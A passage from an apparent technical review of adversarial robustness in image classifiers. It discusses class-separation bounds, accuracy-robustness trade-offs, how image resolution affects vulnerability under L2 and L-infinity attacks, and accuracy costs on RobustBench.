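| Food-30 | 0.82 | 2.27 | 0.65 | 1.86 |
| ResynthDB | 1.28 | 2.70 | 1.17 | 2.46 |

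For Food-30, the average width falls from 0.44 at 32 pixels to 0.10 at 96. The density of a class in a box must be at least 1/Vol somewhere, so *U* is at least *e*<sup>0.82 × 3,072</sup> at 32 pixels, or about 10¹⁰⁹⁴. The formula of Shafahi and colleagues then gives a positive probability only for L2 radii above about 28. The usual CIFAR-10 radius is 0.5, and a radius of 27.7 is enough to turn any 32-pixel image uniformly grey. At 96 pixels, the radius must exceed about 141, while 83 is enough to turn any image grey. The theorem is correct, but it guarantees nothing about these images at any useful radius.

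The exact values of λ are less certain than this conclusion. A box in *d* dimensions has zero volume unless it contains more than *d* images, and the Food-30 classes have only 500 images each. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore made at least 30,000 images per class by flipping, rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing the originals. They regard these copies as a numerical device rather than a faithful sample of the class. A 96-pixel image has 27,648 values, so there was little more than one image per value, compared with about ten at 32 pixels. So few images make the box too thin in some directions, which may explain part of the rise in λ.

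The whole image sets were also confined to small volumes, almost as small as those of the individual classes. Much of the confinement therefore comes from properties that all the images share, such as neighbouring pixels having similar values, rather than from differences between classes. The confinement removes the basis for the claim that adversarial examples are inevitable, but it does not show that the classes are far enough apart for a robust classifier, or explain why trained networks in the same study became easier to fool at higher resolution.

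### Distances between classes

Suppose any two images from different classes are at least 2*r* apart. A classifier that labels each input by its nearest class then withstands every perturbation shorter than *r*, because the perturbed image is still less than *r* from its own class and more than *r* from every other class. This argument works in any norm and at any input dimension. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) prove it using functions that change slowly around the data, and conclude that accuracy and robustness need not conflict.

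The third column gives the largest radius the argument allows, which is half the smallest L-infinity distance measured between training images with different labels.

| Dataset | Smallest distance | Half the distance | Usual radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.369 | 0.3 |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 0.094 | 12/255 | 8/255 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 27/255 | 8/255 |
| Restricted ImageNet (a subset of classes) | 0.180 | 23/255 | 4/255 |

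The distances between test images and training images of other classes were slightly larger, at 0.220 for CIFAR-10 and 0.224 for Restricted ImageNet. Yang and colleagues used a radius of 0.005 for Restricted ImageNet, but the classes are also far enough apart for a radius of 4/255. They found a few exceptions, including an SVHN image that appears twice with different labels and several duplicate or very noisy images in Restricted ImageNet. The SVHN distance in the table excludes three such images.

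These measurements do not settle the question for L2, because they guarantee a distance of only 0.212 on CIFAR-10 and a radius of 0.5 requires a distance of 1.

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, measured L2 distances between images directly. If two images from different classes are no more than two radii apart, an attacker can move both to the same point, and any classifier must mislabel at least one of them. Bhagoji and colleagues took 2,000 training images from each of two classes and formed as many of these conflicting pairs as possible, using each image at most once. If they found 100 pairs, for example, no classifier could have an error rate below 100/4,000, or 2.5%, under attack.

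The L2 radius needed to reduce the best possible classifier to guessing was much larger on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. In L-infinity, the two classes were so far apart that the researchers considered the bounds less interesting. Yang and colleagues report that such bounds are zero at typical radii. Adversarially trained networks did worse than the bounds require, and on CIFAR-10 training failed to converge beyond an L2 radius of 1.5, three times the usual value. A sample of 2,000 images per class probably makes the task look easier than it is, because a larger sample would contain more close pairs.

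### Overlapping classes

If classes overlap, robustness can reduce clean accuracy even for the best possible classifier. Bhagoji and colleagues analyse two classes whose input values follow normal distributions with opposite means. An L-infinity attacker can cancel the difference between the classes in any input value whose mean is smaller in magnitude than the radius, even though that difference helps to classify clean inputs.

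Suppose that each input value has a standard deviation of 1, that the first has a mean of 2 or −2 depending on the class, and that 100 others have means of 0.2 or −0.2. The best classifier for clean inputs uses all 101 values and is 99.8% accurate, but its accuracy falls to 89.8% under an L-infinity attack of radius 0.2. The most robust classifier uses only the first value. It is 96.4% accurate under attack and 97.7% accurate on clean inputs, about 2 percentage points below the best classifier for clean inputs.

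In the same example, robustness to an L2 attacker does not reduce clean accuracy. Noise equally strong in every direction matches the shape of the L2 ball, so a single classifier is best at every radius, including zero. Whether robustness reduces clean accuracy therefore depends on the radius, *d*, and how the shape of the ball relates to the noise in the data.

Tsipras and colleagues had used a similar example to argue that accuracy and robustness may be at odds. Yang and colleagues reply that the classes in this example overlap, whereas those in real datasets are well separated. They add that the proof needs a radius at least as large as the distance between the class means in each weak value. The dispute is therefore about whether real classes overlap within the ball when all possible photographs are counted, not just those in a dataset.

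### New images

Separation within a dataset is weak evidence about photographs outside it. In a set of 50,000 random-noise images, each the size of a CIFAR-10 image, every pair would almost certainly differ by more than 0.9 in L-infinity. With randomly assigned labels, this set would pass the separation test far more easily than CIFAR-10 does, but no classifier could predict the label of a new noise image.

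Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem applies to whole classes, while their measurements cover only particular images. They still expect that high accuracy and robustness are possible on the existing test sets, because close pairs from different classes seem to be rare. The conclusion extends to new images if the available images represent their classes well, but they state this condition as an assumption.

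Khoury and Hadfield-Menell show why such a classifier may be hard to learn. They model each class as a surface of low dimension *k* inside the *d*-dimensional input space. A robust classifier must be correct within ε of every point on the surface, but adversarial training checks it only within ε of the training images. As *d* grows, the balls of radius ε around a fixed number of training images cover a share of this region that shrinks toward zero.

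For example, suppose a class is a flat 10-dimensional surface of volume 1 in a 3,072-dimensional space. By their bound, L2 balls of radius 0.5 around 50,000 training images cover at most 2 × 10⁻¹² of the required region. But a classifier can also be correct outside the balls, so learning is not necessarily harder by the same factor.

A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training image, generalises in this way. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell compare it with a method that guarantees correct answers only inside the balls. For two parallel flat surfaces, the ball-based method needs at least 2<sup>*k*/2</sup> times as many training images as the nearest-neighbour classifier, a factor of 32 for *k* = 10. The number of images each method needs depends on *k*, not *d*, so extra pixels need not require more training images if they add no new kinds of variation.

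Experiments by Yang and colleagues suggest that robust classifiers are hard to learn. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.031, their adversarially trained network had a clean accuracy of 99.8% on training images and 83.5% on test images. Its robust accuracy was about 93% on training images and 43.5% on test images. The network could fit the training images and most of the balls around them, but much of this robustness did not carry over to new images.

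Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting, narrowed the gap. On SVHN, with the TRADES training method, it raised robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4% and clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1%. An ordinary network trained with dropout reached 96.7% clean accuracy. Part of the drop in clean accuracy on SVHN therefore came from the training method rather than the radius.

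### Changes to the true label

The arguments so far assume that an image keeps its true label throughout the ball. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found that this is often false for CIFAR-10 at the usual radius of 8/255. From a small human study of images that AutoAttack had altered to fool their best network, they estimate that people would correctly label about 90% of attacked test images, and that the other 10% or so no longer fit their original labels. In one example, people no longer recognised a horse.

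Their best network had a robust accuracy of 74%, which is 26 percentage points below perfect accuracy but only about 16 below human performance. They also trained networks of different sizes on different amounts of data and extrapolated the results, which suggested that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with unlimited computing power. The agreement with the human figure is suggestive, but the extrapolation goes far beyond the networks they trained. They estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, while their best network used a little over 10²¹.

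The human figure may overstate how well people resist attacks, because the attacks were designed to fool a network. Attacks designed to fool people might fool them more often. Bartoldson and colleagues cite work by Gaziv and colleagues showing that perturbations made against a robust network fool people more easily than those made against an ordinary one.

These results are compatible with the measured distances between classes. No CIFAR-10 training image of another class lies within 54/255 of the horse, but an altered picture that people no longer call a horse lies within 8/255. The nearest-class classifier from the separation argument would still label the altered picture a horse and count as robust, although people would disagree. Separation therefore guarantees that a classifier can keep the dataset's label when an image is altered, but a person would not always give the altered image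 that label.

How such cases count depends on the definition of an adversarial example. Diochnos and colleagues distinguish definitions that compare the classifier's output with the original image's label from those that compare it with the altered image's true label. Standard benchmarks use the original label, so when a perturbation changes the class people see in an image, they penalise a network for outputting the new class and fail to detect the error if it still outputs the old one.

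Bartoldson and colleagues report that Gaziv and colleagues fooled people on high-resolution ImageNet images with small L2 perturbations. An earlier study by Elsayed and colleagues used networks without robust training, and its perturbations fooled people only when they had limited time to look. Neither result gives human accuracy at the customary L-infinity radius of 4/255, so the 90% estimate for CIFAR-10 cannot be carried over to ImageNet.

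## Do trained networks become easier to fool as resolution rises?

As resolution rises, a smaller change per input value is enough to fool an ordinarily trained network, so the network becomes less robust at a fixed L-infinity radius. But the total L2 length of that change usually grows, so the same network can look more robust at a fixed L2 radius. Adversarial training reduces the loss of L-infinity robustness, and almost eliminated it in one experiment on enlarged images.

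### One neuron with many inputs

A linear neuron multiplies each input value by a weight and adds the results. An L-infinity attacker can change each input by up to ε and make every change push the output in the same direction, moving it by up to ε times the sum of the absolute weights. In 2015, Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model like this to predict that vulnerability grows in proportion to the number of inputs, *d*, because doubling the inputs doubles the number of terms in the sum.

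Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that this prediction ignores how the weights are chosen. Before training, programmers usually draw a neuron's weights at random with a variance proportional to 1/*d*, so that its output does not grow with the number of inputs. A typical weight then has a size of about 1/√*d*, and a sum of *d* such terms grows like √*d* instead of *d*. For normally distributed weights with a variance of 1/*d*, the attacker moves the output by

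$$\varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{d}|w_i| \;\approx\; \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\varepsilon\sqrt{d} \;\approx\; 0.80\,\varepsilon\sqrt{d}.$$

At a radius of 8/255, an adversarial perturbation can change the neuron's output by up to 1.4 for a 32-pixel colour image and 9.7 for a 224-pixel one. The neuron's normal output has a typical size of 0.5 at either resolution if the image has a root-mean-square brightness of 0.5. Randomly raising or lowering each pixel value by 8/255 changes the output by only about 0.03, because most of the changes cancel.

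An L2 attacker moves the output by the radius times the L2 norm of the weights. That norm is close to 1 for any *d*, so a radius of 0.5 moves the output by about 0.5 at every resolution. As resolution rises, the neuron becomes more vulnerable at a fixed L-infinity radius but stays equally vulnerable at a fixed L2 radius.

Enlarging an image by replacing each pixel with a *k* × *k* block of copies multiplies the L-infinity attacker's effect on this neuron by *k*. All of the increase comes from patterns that vary within a block. Changing all the pixels in a block by the same amount typically has the same effect as changing the original pixel, because the block's *k*² random weights partly cancel and their sum has the same typical size as the single weight they replaced. A classifier could remove the patterns within blocks by averaging each block first, but a neuron with random weights does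 not do this.

### Deep networks before training

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues extend the result to deep networks. They use the first-order rule that an attack raises the loss by its radius times the dual norm of the gradient *g*, and they scale the radius so that the change per value stays the same, with ε*p* = ε∞*d*<sup>1/*p*</sup>. For an L*p* attack, with 1/*p* + 1/*q* = 1, they prove that

$$\|g\|_q \;\propto\; d^{\,1/q-1/2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \varepsilon_p\,\|g\|_q \;\propto\; \sqrt{d}.$$

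Against an L-infinity attack (*q* = 1), the radius stays fixed and the gradient norm grows like √*d*. Against an L2 attack (*q* = 2), the gradient norm does not depend on *d*, so all the growth in vulnerability comes from enlarging the radius.

The proof makes these assumptions:

- After each neuron comes a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, and it switches off half of the neurons regardless of their weights.
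- The neurons form layers, and each path from input to output passes through a layer at most once.
- The weights have a mean of zero and a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to the neuron, a common choice called He initialisation.
- Weights in different layers are independent, and weights into the same neuron are uncorrelated.
- Every input value has the same pattern of connections to the output. Convolutional networks satisfy this except near the edges of the image.

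The gradient for one input value is a sum over all paths from that value to the output, where each path contributes the product of its weights. A fully connected network with *d* inputs and two hidden layers of *n*₁ and *n*₂ neurons has *n*₁*n*₂ paths from each input value to an output. After the ReLUs switch off half of the neurons, the squared contribution of a path averages 1/(*dn*₁*n*₂). The contributions of different paths are uncorrelated, so the average squared gradient is *n*₁*n*₂/(*dn*₁*n*₂) = 1/*d*. The widths of the hidden layers cancel, so the result depends only on the number of inputs.

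The theorem describes untrained networks, and training breaks several of its assumptions. It also omits residual connections, which let a signal skip layers and are common in image classifiers, although Simon-Gabriel and colleagues expect the same principles to apply. Gradient size is an imperfect measure of vulnerability because, as they note, multiplying all the weights by a constant changes the loss and its gradient without changing any classification.

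Average pooling, which replaces a group of values with their average, can prevent this growth in vulnerability. Each value in a group of *a* has a fixed weight of 1/*a*, much smaller than the usual random weight of about 1/√*a*. If a network shrinks the image to a single position using only average pooling, the theory predicts that its vulnerability to a fixed L-infinity radius no longer depends on *d*, as with block averaging.

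Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by training 20 networks for each of three ways of shrinking the image inside the network. Networks with average pooling were more robust than the others and about as accurate. But their gradients grew roughly tenfold during training, so they kept only part of the predicted protection.

### CIFAR-10 pictures enlarged by copying

To test whether the growth persists after training, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying pixels. They trained a separate network for each size and each strength of adversarial training, including none. Every network had eight convolutional layers and the same number of parameters. At larger sizes, they spaced out each filter's input points so that the filter covered a similar part of the picture.

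After ordinary training, the L1 norm of the gradient on test images still grew in proportion to √*d*, and vulnerability to L-infinity attacks grew with it. Stronger adversarial training slowed this growth and eventually stopped it. At a given L-infinity training radius, clean accuracy was the same at all four image sizes. The trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability was also nearly the same, as if the adversarially trained networks had first shrunk the images to 32 pixels.

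These results date from 2019 and come from small networks and very weak attacks, with a radius of 0.08% of the pixel range (0.2/255, about a fortieth of the usual 8/255). The growth almost disappeared at a training radius of about 0.03/255, where clean accuracy also began to fall. The experiment supports the argument that copied pixels need not make L-infinity robustness harder to achieve, but does not test it at a radius in common use.

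The growth also depended on whether the images were in the training set. On training images, gradients shrank during training and became independent of resolution, even without adversarial training. On test images they grew, and the gap between training and test gradients widened in proportion to √*d*. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that away from the training images, networks tend to return to the large gradients they had before training.

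Long training made the networks easier to fool. On 256-pixel pictures, with little or no adversarial training, the loss on test images began to rise after about 50 passes through the training set, and vulnerability rose with it, while the error rate kept falling. Stopping at the lowest test loss gave a considerably more robust but somewhat less accurate network. So part of the growth in vulnerability with resolution is a form of overfitting.

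### Photographs with real detail

Copied pixels contain no new information, so the CIFAR-10 experiment could at best show that adversarial training removes a disadvantage. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues therefore built a second dataset of about 80,000 photographs at 256 × 256 pixels by merging similar ImageNet classes into 12 larger ones. They then shrank these photographs to make the lower-resolution versions.

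Vulnerability depended on resolution in much the same way as before, but adversarial training now gave a better trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability on the full-size photographs than on the shrunken ones. The networks used the extra detail without becoming correspondingly more vulnerable. The averaging argument guarantees only that the best robust classifier does no worse on larger pictures. These trained networks did better on them, although again only against very weak attacks.

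### More pixels without more variation

*Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2024) explains the growth by comparing two dimensions. The ambient dimension, *d*, is the number of input values. The intrinsic dimension, *m*, is the number of independent directions in which images vary around a typical example. Three methods of estimating *m* give values between 13 and 38 for MNIST, where *d* is 784, and between 9 and 32 for CIFAR-10, where *d* is 3,072.

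A network learns from its training images where to draw its boundary along those *m* directions. In the other *g* = *d* − *m* directions, it only extrapolates the boundary. It still has weights in these directions, which it picks up from small offsets between groups of training images. These weights act like a constant on clean images and do no harm there, but an attacker can exploit them.

Haldar and colleagues prove this for networks with two layers of weights after ordinary training has converged. Their data consist of clusters, and τ is the standard deviation of each cluster's random offset at each input value. With the number and balance of the clusters fixed, some perturbation outside the *m* directions fools the network and has norms of at most about

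$$\|\delta\|_2 \;\lesssim\; \frac{m}{\tau\sqrt{g}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty \;\lesssim\; \frac{m\sqrt{\log g}}{\tau\,g},$$

up to constant factors. If the total length of the offsets stays the same as *d* grows, τ shrinks like 1/√*d*. The L2 bound then levels off, while the L-infinity bound falls towards zero. This is almost the same split between the norms as for a single random neuron, although here the network is fully trained.

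Haldar and colleagues put a uniform grey border around MNIST digits to add input values without adding information. A border leaves the L2 distance between any two digits unchanged, whereas copying pixels increases it, so a fixed L2 radius is directly comparable across border widths. As the border widened, the L2 length of the perturbation needed to fool the networks fell and then levelled off. Robustness in L-infinity also fell. A classifier could ignore the border and lose nothing, so the task was no harder and the added weakness came from training.

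In another experiment, networks learned to distinguish dogs from churches in ImageNet photographs at 64, 128 and 320 pixels. The number of input values grew 25-fold, but the estimated intrinsic dimension hardly changed. One method estimated 12 at every size, and another method's estimate rose only from 28.9 to 31.3. All the networks reached about 99% accuracy on clean images, but the higher-resolution ones were less robust to L-infinity attacks at radii up to 16/255. The experiment used only ordinary training on a simple two-class task, so it does not show whether adversarially trained networks have the same problem.

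Haldar and colleagues suggest that adversarial training may work because perturbed training images spread in all *d* directions, which closes the gap between the two dimensions. This explanation would fit the enlarged CIFAR-10 results, but they offer it as a motivation and do not test it.

### Three image sets at four resolutions

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues ran a much larger experiment in 2026. They shrank the photographs of seeds (VegSeed), the photographs of food (Food-30) and the generated pictures (ResynthDB) to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side. For each dataset at each resolution, they trained four architectures under four conditions: no protection, adversarial training, JPEG compression of the input, and denoising of the input. This gave 16 networks per dataset and resolution, or 192 in all.

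In one study, researchers attacked each network with a version of PGD that looks for the shortest L2 perturbation that fools it. They recorded the mean squared error needed to make the network misclassify 90% of the images it had originally classified correctly. By this measure, networks became easier to fool as resolution rose. For an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on Food-30, the error fell from 3.16 × 10⁻⁴ at 64 pixels to 5.68 × 10⁻⁵ at 400 pixels.

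The table converts the published figures for the adversarially trained ResNet-50 into L2 length and RMS change (the square root of the mean squared error).

| Image set | Unit | 64 pixels | 128 | 256 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food-30 | RMS change | 4.5/255 | 3.1/255 | 2.4/255 | 1.9/255 |
| Food-30 | L2 length | 2.0 | 2.7 | 4.1 | 5.2 |
| VegSeed | RMS change | 4.0/255 | 2.6/255 | 2.2/255 | 1.7/255 |
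| VegSeed | L2 length | 1.7 | 2.2 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| ResynthDB | RMS change | 1.8/255 | 0.73/255 | 0.25/255 | 0.12/255 |
| ResynthDB | L2 length | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.32 |

On Food-30 and VegSeed, networks become easier to fool as resolution rises if we measure the perturbation by its change per value, but harder to fool if we measure its total length. At 400 pixels, a smaller change per value fools them, but the perturbation covers 39 times as many values, so its total length is greater. On ResynthDB, the network becomes easier to fool by both measures.

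If a network used averaging to full effect, fooling it would take the same RMS change at every resolution, so the L2 length would grow 6.25-fold from 64 to 400 pixels, in line with the side length. If it followed the random-neuron calculation, the L2 length would stay the same and the RMS change would shrink 6.25-fold. The results on Food-30 and VegSeed fell between these predictions, with the RMS change shrinking about 2.4-fold and the L2 length growing about 2.6-fold. On ResynthDB, the RMS change shrank 15-fold, much more than under either prediction.

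The contrast between L2 length and RMS change also appears in architectures other than ResNet-50 and in networks without adversarial training. On Food-30 and VegSeed, the L2 length increased for all 32 combinations of architecture and protection as resolution rose from 64 to 400 pixels. For an unprotected ResNet-50 on Food-30, it rose from 0.41 to 0.91, while the RMS change fell from 0.94/255 to 0.33/255. On ResynthDB, the L2 length increased for all eight combinations that used the other two large architectures, EfficientNet and CLIP. It fell for seven of the eight that used ResNet-50 or the smaller MobileNet and stayed the same for the other.

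ResynthDB may be harder because its task is to identify which program generated a picture. All ten programs used the same 100 text prompts, so a picture's subject is little help in identifying its source. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that high resolution does more damage when a classifier must rely on weak cues. If those cues are faint, fine patterns, averaging would remove them along with the attack, so a network that needs them could not use averaging as a defense.

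With the CLIP networks, image resolution can vary while the network's input size stays fixed, because they resize every picture to 224 × 224 pixels before classifying it. They still became easier to fool as resolution rose, measured by RMS change. On Food-30, the L2 length needed to fool the unprotected CLIP network rose only from 0.47 at 256 pixels to 0.54 at 400. If resizing had averaged all the pixels, the length would have risen to about 0.73. Resizing may have given so little protection because the program skipped some pixels.

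### Attacks on a chosen class

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also tested targeted attacks, which must make the network give a particular wrong answer. They extend the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues to show that the extra perturbation needed to reach a chosen target becomes relatively negligible as *d* grows, if each class keeps a minimum share of the cube of valid images and has a bounded density. As with the original theorem, real image classes violate the density condition, so the evidence has to come from the experiment.

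On Food-30, with the most robust network at each resolution, a targeted attack needed 3.6 times the mean squared error of an untargeted one at 64 pixels and 2.6 times at 400. The ratio also fell on VegSeed, from 3.8 to 2.3, but rose on ResynthDB, from 3.5 to 3.9. At a single resolution, the ratio is the same for RMS change and L2 length, and is the square root of the ratio for mean squared error. The absolute gap between the two attacks does depend on the measure. On Food-30, the extra mean squared error needed for a chosen target shrank as resolution rose, but the extra L2 length grew from 1.7 to 3.2.

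### Limits of the 2026 experiment

These were all L2 attacks, so the results are only indirect evidence about L-infinity. An RMS change of 1.9/255 may include much larger changes to a few values, so an attacker who could change each value by at most 1.9/255 might not have succeeded.

The adversarial training was also unusual because its attacks had a radius of 1,000, which is no limit for values between 0 and 1, and stopped as soon as the network gave a wrong answer. They took up to 200 steps with a step size of 0.01. If each step had an L2 length of 0.01, as is usual for an L2 attack, the perturbations could be no longer than 2.0 at any resolution. That allows an RMS change of 4.6/255 at 64 pixels but only 0.74/255 at 400. The high-resolution networks may therefore have trained against smaller changes to each value, which would exaggerate how fast their robustness per value fell. This difference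 in training cannot explain the similar decline in networks without adversarial training.

Networks for larger images usually had higher clean accuracy, and counting only images that a network first classified correctly also hides this advantage. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues note that under very small perturbations, such networks may still classify more images correctly overall, even though attacks need a smaller change to reach a 90% success rate.

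### Larger pictures at test time

Singh and colleagues took ImageNet networks trained adversarially on 224-pixel images and tested them, without retraining, at sizes from 192 to 384 pixels with an L-infinity radius of 4/255. They expected two opposing effects, because larger images often improve clean accuracy but give an L-infinity attacker more values to change.

All the networks were most robust at 256 or 288 pixels, with gains of 0.2 to 2.2 percentage points over 224 pixels. The table gives the percentage accuracy under AutoAttack of the large ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network.

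| L-infinity radius | 192 pixels | 224 | 256 | 288 | 320 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 74.1 | 75.9 | 76.9 | 77.7 | 77.2 |
| 2/255 | 64.6 | 66.9 | 67.9 | 68.6 | 68.4 |
| 4/255 | 53.0 | 56.1 | 57.3 | 57.2 | 56.6 |
| 6/255 | 41.0 | 43.8 | 44.4 | 44.5 | 43.0 |
| 8/255 | 29.5 | 30.4 | 31.0 | 29.8 | 27.9 |

Most of the gain in robust accuracy comes from better accuracy on clean images. Of the clean images that the network classifies correctly, it still classifies about 74% correctly under a 4/255 attack at 224 pixels, 75% at 256 and 73% at 320. Under an 8/255 attack, the share falls from 40% at 224 pixels to 36% at 320. Singh and colleagues suggest that at large radii, raising the resolution strengthens the attack faster than it improves clean accuracy.

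The L2 radius was increased in proportion to side length, from 2 at 224 pixels to 2.6 at 288 and 3.4 at 384, to keep the RMS change constant at 1.3/255.

Singh and colleagues acknowledge that scaling the radius may make the attacker stronger in another respect, because it allows a larger change to a single value or a full change to more values. At 224 pixels, a radius of 2 is enough to change four values from 0 to 1. At 384 pixels, a radius of 3.4 is enough to change 11, which is about the same share of the image's values.

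With this scaling, L2 robustness improved only marginally above 224 pixels. For networks that begin with several small convolutions instead of cutting the image into patches, it stayed very stable even at much higher resolutions. None of these networks had trained on L2 attacks, and the test used 1,000 images and a lighter attack than AutoAttack. The result still shows that an adversarially trained network can keep its robustness per value as an image grows, at least over a moderate range of sizes.

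### Why the results seem to conflict

Some of the disagreement comes from how perturbation size is measured. An experiment that reports L2 length can appear to contradict one that reports RMS change, even if both used the same network.

The studies also trained their networks differently. Ordinary training does not discourage a network from relying on fine patterns that happen to help on the training images, so extra pixels give an attacker more to exploit. Adversarial training at a fixed L-infinity radius penalises reliance on such patterns. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that this kind of training removed the effect of resolution, while Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues did not use a fixed radius and found a decline in robustness.

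Singh and colleagues took networks trained on 224-pixel images and tested them on larger ones without retraining, so their results cannot show whether a network trained from the start on 384-pixel images would be equally robust. Their largest test images also had only about three times as many values as the training images, whereas the 2026 experiment covered a 39-fold range.

A direct test would be to adversarially train networks on the same photographs at several resolutions, using a fixed L-infinity radius of about 4/255, and then attack each network at that radius. None of these four groups did this. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used the most similar design but far smaller radii, so their finding that adversarial training removes the effect of resolution remains untested at the radii researchers normally report.

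## Can accuracy costs on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet be compared?

At the usual L-infinity radii, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by about 8 percentage points on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. This is partly a coincidence, because the ImageNet radius is half as large and the datasets differ in much more than resolution. When both use an L-infinity radius of 8/255, the drop appears to be larger on ImageNet. When both use the same L2 radius, the drop is much smaller on ImageNet, as the scaling of L2 radii with image size would suggest.

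### Costs on the RobustBench leaderboard

In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel compares robust models from RobustBench with several baselines from ordinary training. Some baselines, including the best and median accuracy on record for each dataset, come from Papers with Code, a website that collected published results. The others use the same architecture as each robust model, with accuracies taken from public code libraries or the papers that introduced the architectures.

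The table gives the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points, for the three L-infinity tracks. An exact match means Bunzel found an ordinary accuracy for the same architecture rather than a related one.

| Dataset and radius | Robust models | Against best on record | Against median on record | Against matched architecture | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 12.01 | 11.41 | 7.59 | 7.92 (41 models) |
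| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | 29.47 | 24.34 | 17.47 | 13.96 (10 models) |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 17.88 | 9.48 | 8.52 | 8.52 (30 models) |

The choice of baseline determines whether CIFAR-10 or ImageNet shows the larger accuracy loss. Measured against the best model on record, the loss is 5.9 points larger on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, but measured against the median model it is 1.9 points smaller. The choice matters mainly for ImageNet, where the best and median ordinary accuracies are 91.0% and 82.6%, compared with 99.5% and 98.9% on CIFAR-10. Using a baseline with the same architecture removes most of this ambiguity and leaves a difference of less than one point between the two datasets.

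The accuracy loss also varies widely around the averages. Among exact matches, it ranges from 2.18 to 15.76 points on CIFAR-10, while results on ImageNet range from a gain of 0.39 points to a loss of 20.51.

### Weaknesses of the baselines

Of the 184 matches, 94 are proxies. Bunzel found no published accuracy with ordinary training for WideResNet-70-16, a very large network common on the CIFAR leaderboards, and used the smaller WideResNet-40-8 instead. WideResNet-40-8 reaches 95.34% on CIFAR-10, less than the 96.0% of WideResNet-28-10, which is also smaller than WideResNet-70-16. The proxy probably understates the accuracy WideResNet-70-16 would reach with ordinary training, and so understates the accuracy cost.

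On CIFAR-100, a proxy baseline seems to be wrong. The most robust model there has a clean accuracy of 75.13%, which Bunzel puts 20.21 points below its baseline. That implies a baseline of 95.34%, which is the CIFAR-10 figure for WideResNet-40-8. Measured against the CIFAR-100 baseline of 80.75% for WideResNet-28-10, the drop would be 5.6 points.

This error could change the average considerably. The median CIFAR-100 baseline is 80.75%, so at most half of the 38 baselines are higher. If that entire half were wrongly set to 95.34% instead of 80.75%, correcting them would reduce the average drop in accuracy from 17.47 points to about 10. The 13.96-point figure for exact matches is more reliable, although it comes from only ten models.

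Bunzel counts all 30 ImageNet matches as exact, but some of the robust models have a modified first stage, and he matched these to the closest standard architecture. He used the torchvision library's original weights for the baselines instead of the newer ones, which were trained with an improved recipe. Many recent robust models were also trained with improved recipes, so their measured accuracy loss may be too small. This could explain why one robust model was more accurate than its standard counterpart.

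The averages also mix old and new methods. Robust ImageNet models had an average clean accuracy of 62.56% in 2019 and 77.35% in 2024, while the CIFAR-10 average rose only from 86.99% to 91.42%. A track's average accuracy cost therefore depends on the age of its models. Finally, several captions contradict the tables, which are the source of all the figures above. One caption says that no robust CIFAR-10 model exceeds 64% clean accuracy, but the tables give an average of 87.49%. Another gives costs of 4.8 to 7.8 points for exact CIFAR-10 matches, a much narrower range than in the tables.

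Singh and colleagues provide a better-controlled estimate for ImageNet, because they trained each network with and without adversarial training and tested both versions on the same 5,000 images. They used seven architectures that begin with several small convolutions, known as a convolutional stem. Average clean accuracy was 81.0% after ordinary training and 73.1% after adversarial training at 4/255, a drop of 7.9 points. This supports the leaderboard's figure of 8.52.

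### CIFAR-100 as a control

CIFAR-100 has the same image size and customary radius as CIFAR-10, so the L-infinity balls are identical. The two datasets also have the same number of training images. Yet among exact matches, accuracy drops by an average of 13.96 points on CIFAR-100, compared with 7.92 on CIFAR-10. Neither the input dimension nor the radius can explain this difference.

The two groups of exact matches contain different networks, which weakens the comparison. Singh and colleagues avoid that problem by fine-tuning the same robust ImageNet networks on both datasets at 8/255. They list two of their own networks and two of a vision transformer called XCiT:

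| Network | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-100 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-S | 90.06% | 67.34% | 22.7 |
| XCiT-L | 91.73% | 70.76% | 21.0 |
| ConvNeXt-T with convolutional stem | 92.72% | 72.32% | 20.4 |
| ConvNeXt-B with convolutional stem | 93.55% | 74.83% | 18.7 |

Ordinary networks are also less accurate on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, by 15.3 points for WideResNet-28-10 and by 3.4 points between the best models on record. If the gap for the networks in the table is between these two values, adversarial training lowers their accuracy by at least 3.5 points more on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. The larger drop on CIFAR-100 therefore does not depend on the faulty proxy.

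The same fine-tuning experiment included Flowers-102, a set of flower photographs in 102 classes at 224 pixels. At 8/255, the larger ConvNeXt had a clean accuracy of 83.98% and a robust accuracy of 54.77%. On CIFAR-100, which has almost as many classes but 1/49 as many input values per image, its clean accuracy was 74.83% and its robust accuracy 34.24%. Flowers may be easier to tell apart, but here too the content of the task matters more than the number of pixels.

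### Other differences between the datasets

The table lists the main differences for models on the L-infinity leaderboards.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
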